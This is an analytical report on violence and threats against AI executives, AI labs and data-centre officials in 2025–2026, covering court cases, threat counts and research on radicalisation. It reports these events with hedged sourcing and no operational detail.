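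The first part, "Your Last Warning", has his name on it. In it he wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" because he was going to urge others to kill. He also listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part is about "our impending extinction". The third is a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself.

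Authorities say Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to kill Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). If he wrote the document, he feared extinction from AI, blamed particular people for it and wanted others to attack them too, which makes his motive clearer than in any other case here. An earlier post about "Luigi'ing" technology executives is consistent with this motive.

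Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that FBI agents spent several hours at the accused man's home near Houston on 13 April. The FBI confirmed that its agents were there but would not comment further.

### Federal charges

Moreno-Gama faces two separate prosecutions, because US law allows the federal government and a state to charge a person over the same conduct. The federal case has two charges:

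- Attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives carries between 5 and 20 years in prison. The law covers fire as well as explosives.
- Possession of an unregistered firearm carries up to 10 years. In this law "firearm" includes incendiary devices, so the charge doesn't depend on his having had a gun.

The explosives law applies only to property used in interstate commerce or in an activity that affects it. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary owner-occupied home doesn't qualify. That may be why Villalobos specifies that OpenAI operates in interstate commerce. The only fire was at Altman's houses, but OpenAI's headquarters meets the requirement much more easily.

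US Attorney Craig Missakian said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had acted to change public policy or to coerce officials. Some reports went further. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that Missakian was treating the attack as domestic terrorism. Neither federal charge is a terrorism charge. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but has no separate crime of that name, so the label would matter mainly to the investigation and the sentence.

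The condition may be harder to meet than it sounds. The parts of the document that prosecutors have made public are addressed to Altman and to people who might join in, and they describe executives and investors as targets, not officials. Prosecutors could argue that someone who kills executives to stop AI is trying to change policy by force, but they would still have to show that he wanted to influence the government, not only to punish or stop the people he blamed.

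### State charges and the dispute over intent

The state case is the more serious one. Moreno-Gama faces eight charges in San Francisco, including two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of an incendiary device. Other charges, including attempted arson of an occupied building and attempted criminal threats, concern OpenAI's headquarters. He could receive 19 years to life if convicted, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

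To prove attempted murder in California, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to kill someone and took a direct step towards doing it. His public defender, Diamond Ward, calls the case "a property crime at best". The Next Web (2026) reports that this argument rests on the firebomb having hit a gate. Nobody was hurt, and by early May officials had not said whether Altman was at home at the time.

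None of this rules out attempted murder. Someone who shoots at a person and misses has still tried to kill, and the same can be true of someone who attacks a house whose owner turns out to be away. Where the firebomb hit matters mainly as evidence of what he was trying to do. Someone who only wanted to damage a gate would be unlikely to carry a document about killing its owner, so the document is probably the prosecution's best evidence of intent.

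Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that Assistant District Attorney Heather Trevisan told the bail hearing Moreno-Gama had planned for weeks and had travelled with weapons and a list of targets. She alleged that he wanted to kill the people in the house or drive them out and kill them as they left. She said it was "frankly luck" that nobody was hurt.

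The defence suggests that Altman's wealth explains the severity of the charges. Ward accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win a billionaire's support, and her colleague Nuha Abusamra asked whether the court would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim were an ordinary person. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said it would make no difference. An allegation that someone travelled across the country to kill a person and then firebombed the house would be serious whoever lived there, although an attack on a famous executive does get more attention from prosecutors and the press.

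### The defence's account of a mental health crisis

Ward says that Moreno-Gama has a history of autism and mental illness and was in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. Until then, she says, he had been a normal 20-year-old who worked at a pizzeria, attended community college and had no criminal record. He started seeing a psychiatrist in February and received more than one diagnosis. His parents said in a statement that they had been trying to get him effective treatment.

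Jenkins rejected this account soon after the attack, saying there was no evidence of mental illness. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* quotes her as seeing "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be".

That claim now looks too strong. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a court heard in July that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion. Under this Californian procedure, a judge suspends a prosecution so that the defendant can get treatment, and may later dismiss the charges. A diagnosis doesn't establish what he was thinking on the night of the attack, and the medical evidence is mostly private. Trevisan complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, and Ward replied that prosecutors weren't yet entitled to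 any more.

Both sides could be partly right. A seriously ill person can still choose a target for political reasons, and weeks of planning don't rule out psychosis. In California, defendants can use evidence of a mental disorder to argue that they did not actually form the intent a crime requires. A jury might therefore accept that he threw the firebomb because he feared AI and still have to decide whether he intended to kill.

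Judge Kenneth Wine kept Moreno-Gama in jail. He said Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but that his own job at a bail hearing was to protect the public. Wine called it extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently".

### The search for a possible helper

Nobody else is known to face charges over the attack, but police have looked into whether Moreno-Gama had help. Leanne Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) summarises records that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. The records show that police were trying to identify a young woman who called his hotel on 8 April, two days before the attack, to ask for a late checkout for him.

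The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. A friend, a relative or someone he had just met might make such a call without knowing anything about an attack. But it suggests that another person knew where he was staying, which is enough reason for police to want to speak to her.

Moreno-Gama spent the night of 8 April in Redding, in northern California, and checked back into the San Francisco hotel the next day. Authorities had not explained the trip by June. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a hotel room registered to him, which fits the prosecution's claim that he had brought one.

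### Where both prosecutions stand

The state case has gone further in public than the federal one. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May, and the judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation. A week later Wine ordered Moreno-Gama to stay in custody until trial. Maxwell reported in June that the defence was seeking diversion, but on 8 July Ward said the defence wasn't pursuing it for now.

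At the July hearing, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August after Moreno-Gama asked for more time. At a preliminary hearing, prosecutors call witnesses or present other evidence, and a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, without ruling on guilt.

In the federal case, a magistrate judge placed Moreno-Gama in the custody of the US Marshals and scheduled a preliminary hearing for 12 May. His federal defender, Jodi Linker, did not ask for his release because the state was already holding him, but reserved the right to ask later. The state and federal charges were still pending in July, and neither case is known to have reached a trial, plea bargain or verdict since.

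### His contact with campaigners

Moreno-Gama had online contact with both of the main protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI found 34 messages from him on its Discord chat server and considered one ambiguous, presumably the one about it being "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned.

He read and wrote in places where people discuss extinction risk, but these contacts don't show that he held any position in either group or that anyone there knew of a plan. Anyone can join a public chat server, and 34 messages is not many. Both groups have an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him, though other members could have contradicted their accounts if they had seen something worse.

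In hindsight, his question to Stop AI is the most worrying of these exchanges. He may have been looking for people who would approve of violence, or checking how freely he could speak, but one question isn't enough to tell which. If he wanted approval, he doesn't seem to have found it there.

Moreno-Gama also gave a podcast interview. An interview is weaker evidence of a tie to any group, because podcast guests needn't belong to one.

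In the affidavit, Villalobos doesn't mention PauseAI or Stop AI, or allege that any campaigner helped him. An affidavit can omit unnecessary details, so this doesn't rule out that someone helped him, but there is no public evidence that either group took part. Whether the movement's forecasts encouraged him is a separate question.

### The shooting near Altman's house

Two days after the attack, there was a shooting near Altman's house. OpenAI said it was unrelated. The only known connections between the two events are their timing and location.

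Counting the shooting as anti-AI violence would require evidence of the shooter's motive, such as a message about AI or a link to someone with a grievance against OpenAI. Evidence that the shooter was aiming at Altman's house would at least make a connection plausible. Gunfire happens in large cities for many reasons, and reporters were watching this street unusually closely, so they were likely to report a shooting there that they might have ignored a week earlier.

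OpenAI's statement isn't proof, but the company knew more than most outsiders about threats to Altman and had no obvious reason to dismiss a second attack on him. Counting the shooting would also double the number of alleged attacks on AI executives' homes on record, from one to two, and make an isolated case look like the start of a campaign.

### Threats against Anthropic's staff

On 15 April, five days after the firebombing, a man got into the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco offices and showed a security guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes it from records that the Wall Street Journal saw.

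The man's words were literally a warning. He might have believed that someone else was planning a murder, or he might have been making a threat in the form of a warning. The distinction matters legally because a warning about someone else's plans isn't a true threat. Either way, the guard had to treat a stranger with an executive's name on an envelope as a possible danger.

That same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin the children of the company's employees as "punishment" for an alleged theft. The threat was far more explicit and cruel than anything the man in the lobby said. Unlike Moreno-Gama's, his stated grievance concerned a theft rather than extinction.

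Ellis and colleagues report that San Francisco police responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. They describe a "surge" of violent rhetoric and threats, but only one "serious attempt at harm". Police records may not accurately show how fast threats are increasing. Anthropic has begun routinely reporting threats to police departments across the country, according to The American Prospect, so the number of reports could rise even if the number of threats did not. Threats may well have increased after the attack on Altman's home, but "several" cases are too few to estimate by how much.

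Some of these reports concern things people said in private. In 2025 Anthropic called the police about a man because of something he had told its chatbot, Claude. The American Prospect and Common Dreams both mention the case in articles about the company's monitoring. What a person tells a chatbot may be a real plan, venting or fiction, and it doesn't frighten anyone unless the company reads it. Counting such cases as threats to staff would mix statements people sent to their targets with statements they may never have meant anyone to see.

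### The vandalism at Mila in Montreal

The clearest case outside the United States is the vandalism of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. At about 11:45 p.m. on 15 September 2026, roughly ten people smashed several of its windows and sprayed graffiti on the building, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). Police arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on Canadian news coverage, reports that police later released her without conditions. Vandals also damaged a nearby building belonging to an AI company that the coverage doesn't name.

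Police reported broken windows and graffiti at Mila's offices but did not mention anyone going inside to search or wrecking the interior, so "ransack" is a strong word for what they described. Mila is a research institute, not an AI company like OpenAI or Anthropic. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the most prominent scientists warning about extinction risk from AI.

Wilkins links the damage to anxiety about an AI "doomsday", but the graffiti he describes suggests a different complaint. One slogan called on people to "burn the data centers", which would be illegal damage to property. It named no site and gave no reason, so it doesn't show which objections to data centres the vandals had.

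The timing suggests a link to ALL IN, an AI industry conference that drew more than 6,500 people to Montreal. The vandals struck the night before a protest outside the conference. Salomé Maari (2026) reports in *« On vit dans une dystopie »* that protesters there, many of them masked, chanted that everyone hates AI and called for people to burn down data centres. One woman had come from Sherbrooke to oppose a data centre planned 600 metres from homes. She objected to its water use, electricity demand and noise, and to the use of such sites for surveillance and military targeting. A member of PauseAI's Canadian group said he was glad that the public was becoming aware of the risks of advanced AI.

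Nobody has shown that protesters broke the windows. Similar slogans suggest similar politics, but slogans are easy to copy, and the protesters had very different aims.

The protest turned violent on the afternoon of 16 September. William Wilson, an independent photojournalist covering it, says a police officer pepper-sprayed him in the face, and that officers then pushed him down, kicked him and hit him with batons. He says he had identified himself as a journalist several times. Maari saw photographs of his bruises and cuts, and Wilson says he spent about eight hours in hospital. His allegation against the police is separate from the vandalism, but it is the only report of an injury connected with these events.

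### Incidents from November 2025 to September 2026

The table omits the shooting near Altman's house, for which there is no evidence of an anti-AI motive. It also omits the case of the man who confided in Claude, as well as door blockades and office occupations, which were direct action rather than attacks.

| Date | Target | Alleged motive | Injuries | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | OpenAI staff in San Francisco | Opposition to AGI; Kirchner's exact intentions are unclear | None known | No charges known |
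| 10 April 2026 | Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Fear of extinction from AI, according to the document found on Moreno-Gama | None | State and federal charges pending as of July 2026; not guilty plea in the state case |
| 15 April 2026 | An Anthropic executive | Unknown; the man said he was giving a warning | None | No arrest at the scene |
| April 2026 | Children of Anthropic employees | "Punishment" for an alleged theft | None known | No charges known |
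| 15 September 2026 | Mila and a nearby AI company's building in Montreal | Hostility to data centres, judging by the graffiti | None known | One woman arrested and released without conditions |

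## Threats and violence over data-centre decisions

Four days before the attack on Sam Altman's home, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Officials in Michigan, Iowa and Georgia later reported threats over similar projects, and prosecutors in Arizona charged a man over an explosion at a substation that supplies a data centre. Police have identified suspects in only a few of these cases, so the motives are often uncertain.

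### The shooting at Ron Gibson's home

Ron Gibson, a member of Indianapolis's City-County Council, said in a statement that someone fired 13 rounds at his front door at about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April 2026 and left a note on the doorstep that read "No Data Centers" (WFYI, 2026). Police later found evidence of gunfire at the house. Nobody was hurt, but Gibson told CBS News that the shooting had endangered his child.

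According to Moneywise, Gibson heard several loud bangs but went back to bed without turning on a light, and noticed the bullet holes only after a morning trip to the gym. Police arrived at around 9 a.m., some eight hours after the shooting, a delay that may have made the gunman harder to trace.

Gibson had backed a data centre that the developer Metrobloks wants to build in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood. The city's Metropolitan Development Commission approved it on 1 April, five days before the shooting, as Good Morning America (2026) reported. The timing and the note suggest that the gunman was angry about that project, though the note doesn't mention it or give a reason for opposing data centres.

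City police are leading the investigation with help from the FBI. They called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted", meaning roughly that they thought someone had chosen Gibson's house and the wider public wasn't in danger. They had arrested nobody by that Thursday, and no arrest has been publicly reported since.

Protect Martindale Brightwood, the neighbourhood group fighting the Metrobloks project, condemned the shooting at once. "We will not allow violence to define this movement," it said in a statement quoted by Mirror Indy (2026). The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group that promotes data centres, blamed the "increasingly heated and false language" of opponents, according to Heatmap News. There is no suspect, so nobody can know what the gunman had read or heard.

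The Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman's home came in the same week, but the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that two incidents don't establish a unified movement. The documents from the two cases also point to different grievances. The one police found on Altman's alleged attacker was about human extinction, while the Indianapolis note was about data centres.

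### Marshall, Salix and Box Elder County

Threats over data centres became a national story in August 2026. On 3 August the council in Marshall, Michigan, passed a one-year moratorium on new data centres, a measure opponents in many towns ask for. On 12 August police told the mayor, Scott Wolfersberger, about a credible death threat against council members tied to the local project. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reports that police had identified no suspect and that nobody knew whether the sender supported or opposed data centres.

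The threat could have come from a supporter furious at losing a sale or a construction job, or from an opponent who thought a one-year pause was too weak. Marshall therefore doesn't belong on a list of threats by opponents of data centres, even though the threat was clearly over a data centre. James Hackworth, a councillor, called it "a legitimate death threat" and said people were free to disagree, protest and vote the council out.

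Opponents are more likely suspects in Salix, Iowa, a town of about 300 people. In April the town annexed 900 acres of farmland for a site that Google is evaluating. The mayor, Kevin Nelson, says the first threats came in May. In August, Facebook posts put the town's government "in the crosshairs", and the council postponed a vote on a moratorium. Nelson said the posts called for "various death and terroristic type things" against the entire city government. The county sheriff's office is investigating the posts.

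The Salix council met a week late, on 20 August, and rejected the moratorium by 3 votes to 2. Nelson called police officers into the room during the meeting. There is no evidence that the threats changed anyone's vote. Woodbury County is challenging the annexation in court, which could stop the project regardless of the council's position.

In Box Elder County, Utah, a commissioner who had approved a data centre told the broadcaster KSL that police were stationed outside his house. Their presence shows how seriously the authorities took the danger, but it isn't evidence of what anyone had said to him.

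Tom's Hardware also cites a 21 August NBC News report that city leaders across the country were receiving death threats whichever way they voted. Most of the other cases in which the decision is known involve officials who approved a project. Council members in Marietta, Georgia, received threats within days of approving a data centre by 5 votes to 2, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city council members receive threats after approving controversial data center* (2026).

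The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where developers were building a contested data centre, resigned in May, citing death threats. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) mentions the resignation in a review of online opposition to data centres. Township treasurers are little known outside their area and usually have none of the protection available to technology executives. Of all the reported threats, these had the clearest practical effect, because they helped to drive someone out of office.

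Sheriff's deputies in El Centro, California, arrested a 22-year-old man who had allegedly threatened a local data-centre developer in a Facebook group. He faces a felony charge, according to MCAC's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*. County officials called the threats explicit but didn't publish them, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were.

The Soufan Center also lists a plot that the authorities disrupted in June, allegedly to kill senior government officials at a UFC fighting event at the White House. The plotters' grievances reportedly included data centres' water use. The plot is weak evidence about the danger from data-centre disputes, because water use was one grievance among several and the targets were national officials with no vote on any local project.

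### Attempts to count the threats

The Soufan Center, a non-partisan research group that studies political violence, has published the most detailed work on how common these threats are. It has reviewed online hostility to data centres three times, using different material each time.

The first review, The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025), came out five months before the Indianapolis shooting. It reported that threats to sabotage data centres had "proliferated" over the previous year. A common theme was that people should destroy the centres before the centres destroyed their livelihoods. Many posts named chief executives and mentioned their wealth, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk received the most abuse.

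By May 2026 the researchers had noticed more direct threats against people. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) still found that physical sabotage was the most common threat, but some of the most threatening language appeared in arguments over local decisions. The third review, from July, covers a full year and explains its methods best.

| Review | Period | Material and method | What counted as a threat | Finding |
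|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Soufan Center, November 2025 | roughly the previous year | online comments about new data centres; platforms not named | threats of physical sabotage; no fuller definition | threats had "proliferated"; no number |
| The Soufan Center, May 2026 | the months since the first review | anti-AI posts, read by hand and collected automatically | sabotage threats and direct threats against people or companies; no fuller definition | a "small but growing" number of violent comments; no number |
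| The Soufan Center, July 2026 | July 2025 to July 2026 | posts about data centres, mainly on X and Reddit, collected automatically and by hand | anything from harassment and intimidation to direct threats of violence, credible or not | hundreds of posts and comments, a small fraction of the total |

These reviews can't be combined to show a trend. The May review looked at hostility to AI in general, whereas the July review looked only at discussion of data centres, and neither of the first two gives a number comparable with the third. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the centre, told Heatmap News, in a remark quoted by the Miami Herald, that the rise began in early 2024. That is well before the period any of the three reviews measured.

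The July review found that the volume of posts about data centres jumped in April 2026 and stayed higher afterwards, while threats came "in intermittent bursts that subsequently dissipate". Tom's Hardware, apparently drawing on this review, went further in August by saying that threats had "stayed elevated since April". There may well have been more threats in total after April, but the review doesn't show a lasting rise.

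"Hundreds" is also hard to interpret. The researchers included posts they didn't find credible, such as wishes to see "a data center" burn with no particular building in mind. People also posted animated images of fires and guillotines under announcements of new projects, with no clear sign that they meant to act. Counting these posts makes the danger look bigger than it is. But an automated search will probably miss some posts by users who misspell words like "arson" or replace them with emojis to get past moderators.

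A more serious gap is that the July review drew mainly on X and Reddit, while the threats in Salix and El Centro both appeared on Facebook, in local discussions where people know who sits on the council. The review found that most direct threats of violence were aimed at infrastructure and only a small minority at people such as council members and planning commissioners. The share aimed at people might be much higher on a town's own Facebook page than among strangers arguing on X.

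No one has published a national count of threats against local officials over data centres. The US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, were investigating no threats motivated by data centres in April, according to Gadget Review's *Capitol Police Intelligence Unit Tracks AI Data Center Critics*. This is consistent with the threats reported locally, since members of Congress rarely decide whether a particular data centre gets built.

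The evidence shows that threats have reached officials in several states and are a small part of a very large dispute over data centres, but not how fast they are growing. For an official, the number of threats matters less than whether a particular person is serious. The Counter Extremism Project suggests that investigators look for a specific target and signs that someone is moving towards action, because opposition to AI alone is almost no help in identifying who is dangerous.

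### Whether opponents have sabotaged a data centre

There is no public record of AI's opponents putting an AI data centre out of service. They have attacked at least one building, and people have damaged electrical equipment in two cases with some connection to data centres.

In July 2026, members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. They objected to its electricity use and to the undemocratic power of a small group of very rich people. The Soufan Center presents the incident as an escalation but mentions no damage or interruption. Throwing chemicals went further than blocking a gate, but "sabotage" is a strong word for it if the data centre kept running.

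The most serious American case is in Mesa, Arizona, where prosecutors allege that Xander McLendon, 23, broke into a fenced substation on 21 June 2026 and set off an improvised explosive device. The substation belongs to the utility Salt River Project and supplies a nearby data centre. *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026) puts the damage at nearly $148,000. McLendon was burned, called the emergency services and reached hospital in critical condition, according to *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (Focal News, 2026).

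A grand jury indicted McLendon on five felony charges: arson, burglary, criminal damage and two counts of misconduct involving weapons. He is in custody on a $1 million bond, and his trial is scheduled for 10 March 2027.

The authorities have not given a motive for the alleged attack on the electricity grid, and none of the five charges requires prosecutors to prove a political one. News reports mention the data centre prominently, but they do not mention any interruption there, and someone might attack a substation for many reasons. If evidence at the trial shows that McLendon was trying to cut the data centre's power, this would be the first known bombing aimed at an American data centre.

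On 3 January 2026, arsonists destroyed power cables in south-west Berlin and cut off about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, most of them until 7 January. A statement in the name of the Volcano Group, which has claimed attacks on German infrastructure since 2011, said the targets were the fossil-fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026) reports that the statement urged others to sabotage data centres and the chip industry, along with air travel, yachts and golf courses.

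The Berlin fire did far more harm than any other incident described here, and nearly all of it fell on people with no connection to AI. The group apologised to poorer residents and later said it would have chosen a warmer time of year if it had known the consequences. German federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, but police haven't publicly identified anyone. People claiming to be the group's original members disowned the attack, and nobody has been able to verify who wrote any of the statements.

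Discussions of this violence sometimes include two other kinds of destruction. During protests over corruption, inequality and unemployment in Nepal in 2025, demonstrators set fire to a non-AI data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that drones hit Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. Those wartime strikes show how vulnerable the buildings are, but they aren't evidence of public hostility to AI.

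The violence people threaten online differs widely from the violence they commit. Sabotage was the most common violent threat in all three of the Soufan Center's reviews, but the best-known American attack over a data centre was on a councillor's front door. Councillors usually lack the fences, cameras and guards typical of a large data centre. That may explain part of the difference, but there have been too few attacks to tell.

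### Arrests at public meetings

Arrests of residents have been far more common than attacks on officials or buildings. *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) counts at least 37 arrests in the United States between January and early August 2026. In another 12 cases police stepped in to keep protesters or speakers away from officials. Wilkins thinks the true number of interventions is much higher, because they seldom make the news.

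Wilkins calls the number of arrests "astounding". It amounts to about one arrest over seven months for every 23 of the 843 opposition groups in Data Center Watch's latest count. Most people who attend a hearing about a data centre are not arrested, but several of the arrests were for conduct that hardly seems to call for the police.

In Oklahoma, police arrested a farmer who had gone a few seconds over the time limit at a town hall meeting. In Kansas, police dragged a teacher out of a meeting for clapping after someone else spoke against a data centre. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes both cases and notes that the people arrested this year came from across the political spectrum.

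In May, Pablo Payan, a 42-year-old maintenance manager, wanted to speak at a meeting in Hobart, Indiana, about a large Amazon data centre, but he refused to identify himself for the record. Officers began to escort him out. Payan says he asked why and they then arrested him for criminal trespass and disorderly conduct. He called it "a flex of power" and thought it was meant to intimidate anyone else who wanted to speak.

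Officials have ordinary reasons for such rules. A time limit lets more people speak, and a name tells the council whether it is hearing from a resident. These meetings can also be hard to run. OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) describes hearings that last for hours while angry crowds take turns attacking a proposal, and some cities have had to move them outdoors to fit everyone. After the shooting in Indianapolis, a chair might understandably call an officer sooner than before.

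US courts generally treat the public-comment period of a council meeting as a limited public forum. A council may limit speakers to a few minutes each and to the subject on the agenda, and it may remove someone who disrupts the meeting, but it may not enforce its rules against only one side. In the Kansas case, the important question is whether anyone who clapped for the developer would also have had to leave. Even where an arrest is lawful, it seems a poor response to a speech that runs a few seconds over, since the chair could turn off the microphone instead.

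Some councils have gone further and closed public comment, according to Tom's Hardware's August report. Others have postponed decisions, as Salix did. In Memphis, where Musk's xAI has built data centres, a council meeting on the subject fell into chaos in October. Gainor (2026), in *After a city council meeting on data centers devolved into chaos*, reports that the council was due to vote on 20 October on whether to pause new data centres for up to a year.

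Ending public comment harms residents much more than postponing a vote for a week, which does little harm if they can still speak when it takes place. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, told OPB that in practice only a local government can reject a data centre. Residents who can't address the council, most of whom have threatened nobody, therefore lose their most direct chance to influence the decision.

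Objections to the arrests come from the right as well as the left. A commentator in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, accuses the authorities of treating ordinary citizens as dangerous because they don't want to give up their land and power to big technology companies. The accusation is unfair to officials who have received death threats, but it is a reasonable complaint about the arrest of someone who clapped. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026), from late September, describes both officials who are afraid of the public and residents who leave meetings in handcuffs.

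## What research says about how grievance turns into violence

If Gallup's figure of 39% is right, about 100 million American adults think AI does more harm than good. Very few of them have hurt anyone over it or tried to. Research on radicalisation, the process by which a person comes to support or commit political violence, is fairly good at explaining why so many people are angry but much worse at explaining why one of them throws a firebomb.

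### Lubrano's three dimensions of grievance

Anti-technology extremism means wanting to use violence to destroy technology in general or one particular technology. In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) traces resistance to technology from the Luddites to the present and finds that the same three dimensions of grievance recur.

- The material dimension is about livelihoods. A machine takes over a trade, and the people who practised it lose income and bargaining power.
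- The ontological dimension is about identity, meaning people's sense of who they are and of their ties to each other and to nature. The 64% of Americans who told Elon University that AI would undermine their sense of purpose have a complaint of this kind.
- The existential dimension is about survival, and includes the fear that technology will eventually destroy humanity.

Someone can hold all three grievances without wanting to hurt anybody. Lubrano finds the advocates of violence within the existential dimension, among people who have given up on regulating technology and want to bring down industrial society. They belong to three political camps with little else in common. Insurrectionary anarchists think a technological elite is building a "prison-society". Eco-extremists side with nature against human beings in general, while eco-fascists believe technology cuts a supposedly pure race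 off from its land. All three camps see technology as one connected "megamachine", so they think it is pointless to fix or ban a single device.

Fear of extinction from AI doesn't fit Lubrano's account well. AI-risk campaigners also forecast a catastrophe, but they don't believe in a megamachine. PauseAI lets its members use AI, and it wants a treaty, the kind of regulation Lubrano's extremists have stopped believing in. The published parts of the document police found on Sam Altman's alleged attacker don't call for an end to industry in general. The January fire in Berlin fits much better, if the statement claiming responsibility was genuine, because its writers condemned far more than AI.

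Lubrano called anti-technology extremists "still a fringe movement" in May 2025 and thought proportionate police and intelligence work should be enough to contain them. The attacks of 2026 came later, but they were few and had different apparent motives, so they don't obviously disprove his assessment.

### Veilleux-Lepage's framework

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, built on Lubrano's work in April 2026. Terrorism researchers mostly ask how terrorists might use AI. Veilleux-Lepage asks whether AI is creating the conditions in which people turn to violence, even if the attackers never use it themselves. He sorts the grievances into three domains:

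- The economic order covers lost jobs, concentrated wealth, and the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours.
- State and institutional power covers governments that fail to regulate AI, or that use it for surveillance, policing and war. Extinction risk belongs here too, because people who fear it often think institutions are too slow, or too close to the industry, to prevent it.
- The social and personal fabric covers loneliness, loss of identity and direct injury, such as a death that a family blames on a chatbot. The person with the grievance may be a parent or partner of the one who was hurt.

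Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that these domains overlap with Lubrano's dimensions. His main addition is the accountability gap, which he defines as harm that no identifiable person decided to cause. Suppose an insurer's software rejects a claim for a patient's treatment. The engineers who designed the software had never heard of the patient, the insurer bought it to handle claims in bulk, and the clerk on the phone can't overrule it. Everyone involved can truthfully deny having made the decision.

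Veilleux-Lepage argues that anger in such cases moves to whoever or whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a councillor or a building. The Counter Extremism Project makes the same point about data centres, which give an otherwise intangible system "a physical address". Veilleux-Lepage also expects some attackers to switch targets. If executives hire more guards, an attacker may settle for someone easier to reach, who may have had much less to do with the harm.

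Veilleux-Lepage also describes a tempo problem, in which AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt. Courts, unions, regulators and retraining schemes turn grievances into remedies, but they take years to adjust. A person with a real complaint then finds nobody ready to deal with it and may conclude that every peaceful route is closed. He regards that conclusion as the most consistent precondition for a grievance to become violent.

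He acknowledges that his framework is theoretical. He builds it from historical analogies and a few early cases, tests no hypothesis against representative data, and doesn't predict when violence will happen or how much there will be. His material comes mostly from North America, Britain and Western Europe, so the pattern could be quite different in China or India. He also accepts that hundreds of millions of people share these grievances while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them, so the grievances are at most necessary for violence and far from sufficient.

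Even "necessary" may not mean much here. Most anger concerns money, power or personal life, so it is hard to imagine an attack on an AI company that would fall outside all three domains. If any attack would fit the scheme, the fact that a particular one fits is not evidence for it. The accountability gap and the tempo problem are more specific, so evidence could show that they are wrong.

### How well the theory fits the attacks of 2026

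Veilleux-Lepage opens with the attacks on the homes of Altman and of Ron Gibson, the Indianapolis councillor, but neither attack shows much of an accountability gap. Altman runs OpenAI, and Gibson had publicly supported the data centre. If the apparent motives are the real ones, both attackers targeted someone who had made a decision they hated, rather than a substitute.

The vandalism in Montreal is a better example. The graffiti was about data centres, but the building was a research institute. It looks as if the vandals took their anger out on the nearest building associated with AI, though they may have had other reasons for choosing it. The clearest support for the theory would be an attack by someone who had been denied benefits or treatment by an algorithm, but no known incident fits that description.

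More evidence supports the idea that people support violence when they think peaceful routes are closed. PsyPost's *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* describes a survey that asked people whether public officials care about their opinions. Among those who thought officials don't care, angrier people were more supportive of acts such as sending threatening messages to party leaders. UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*, an overview of the surveys it has run since 2022, reports that people who said "I gave up on politics" became more supportive of political violence over the following survey year, while people whose finances improved became less supportive.

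Alienation doesn't always increase support for violence, though. *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey in four European countries. People who felt that society shut their group out were more likely to support violence, but their feelings about politics could strengthen or weaken that link. A theory that predicts violence from the total number of alienated people will overestimate the danger.

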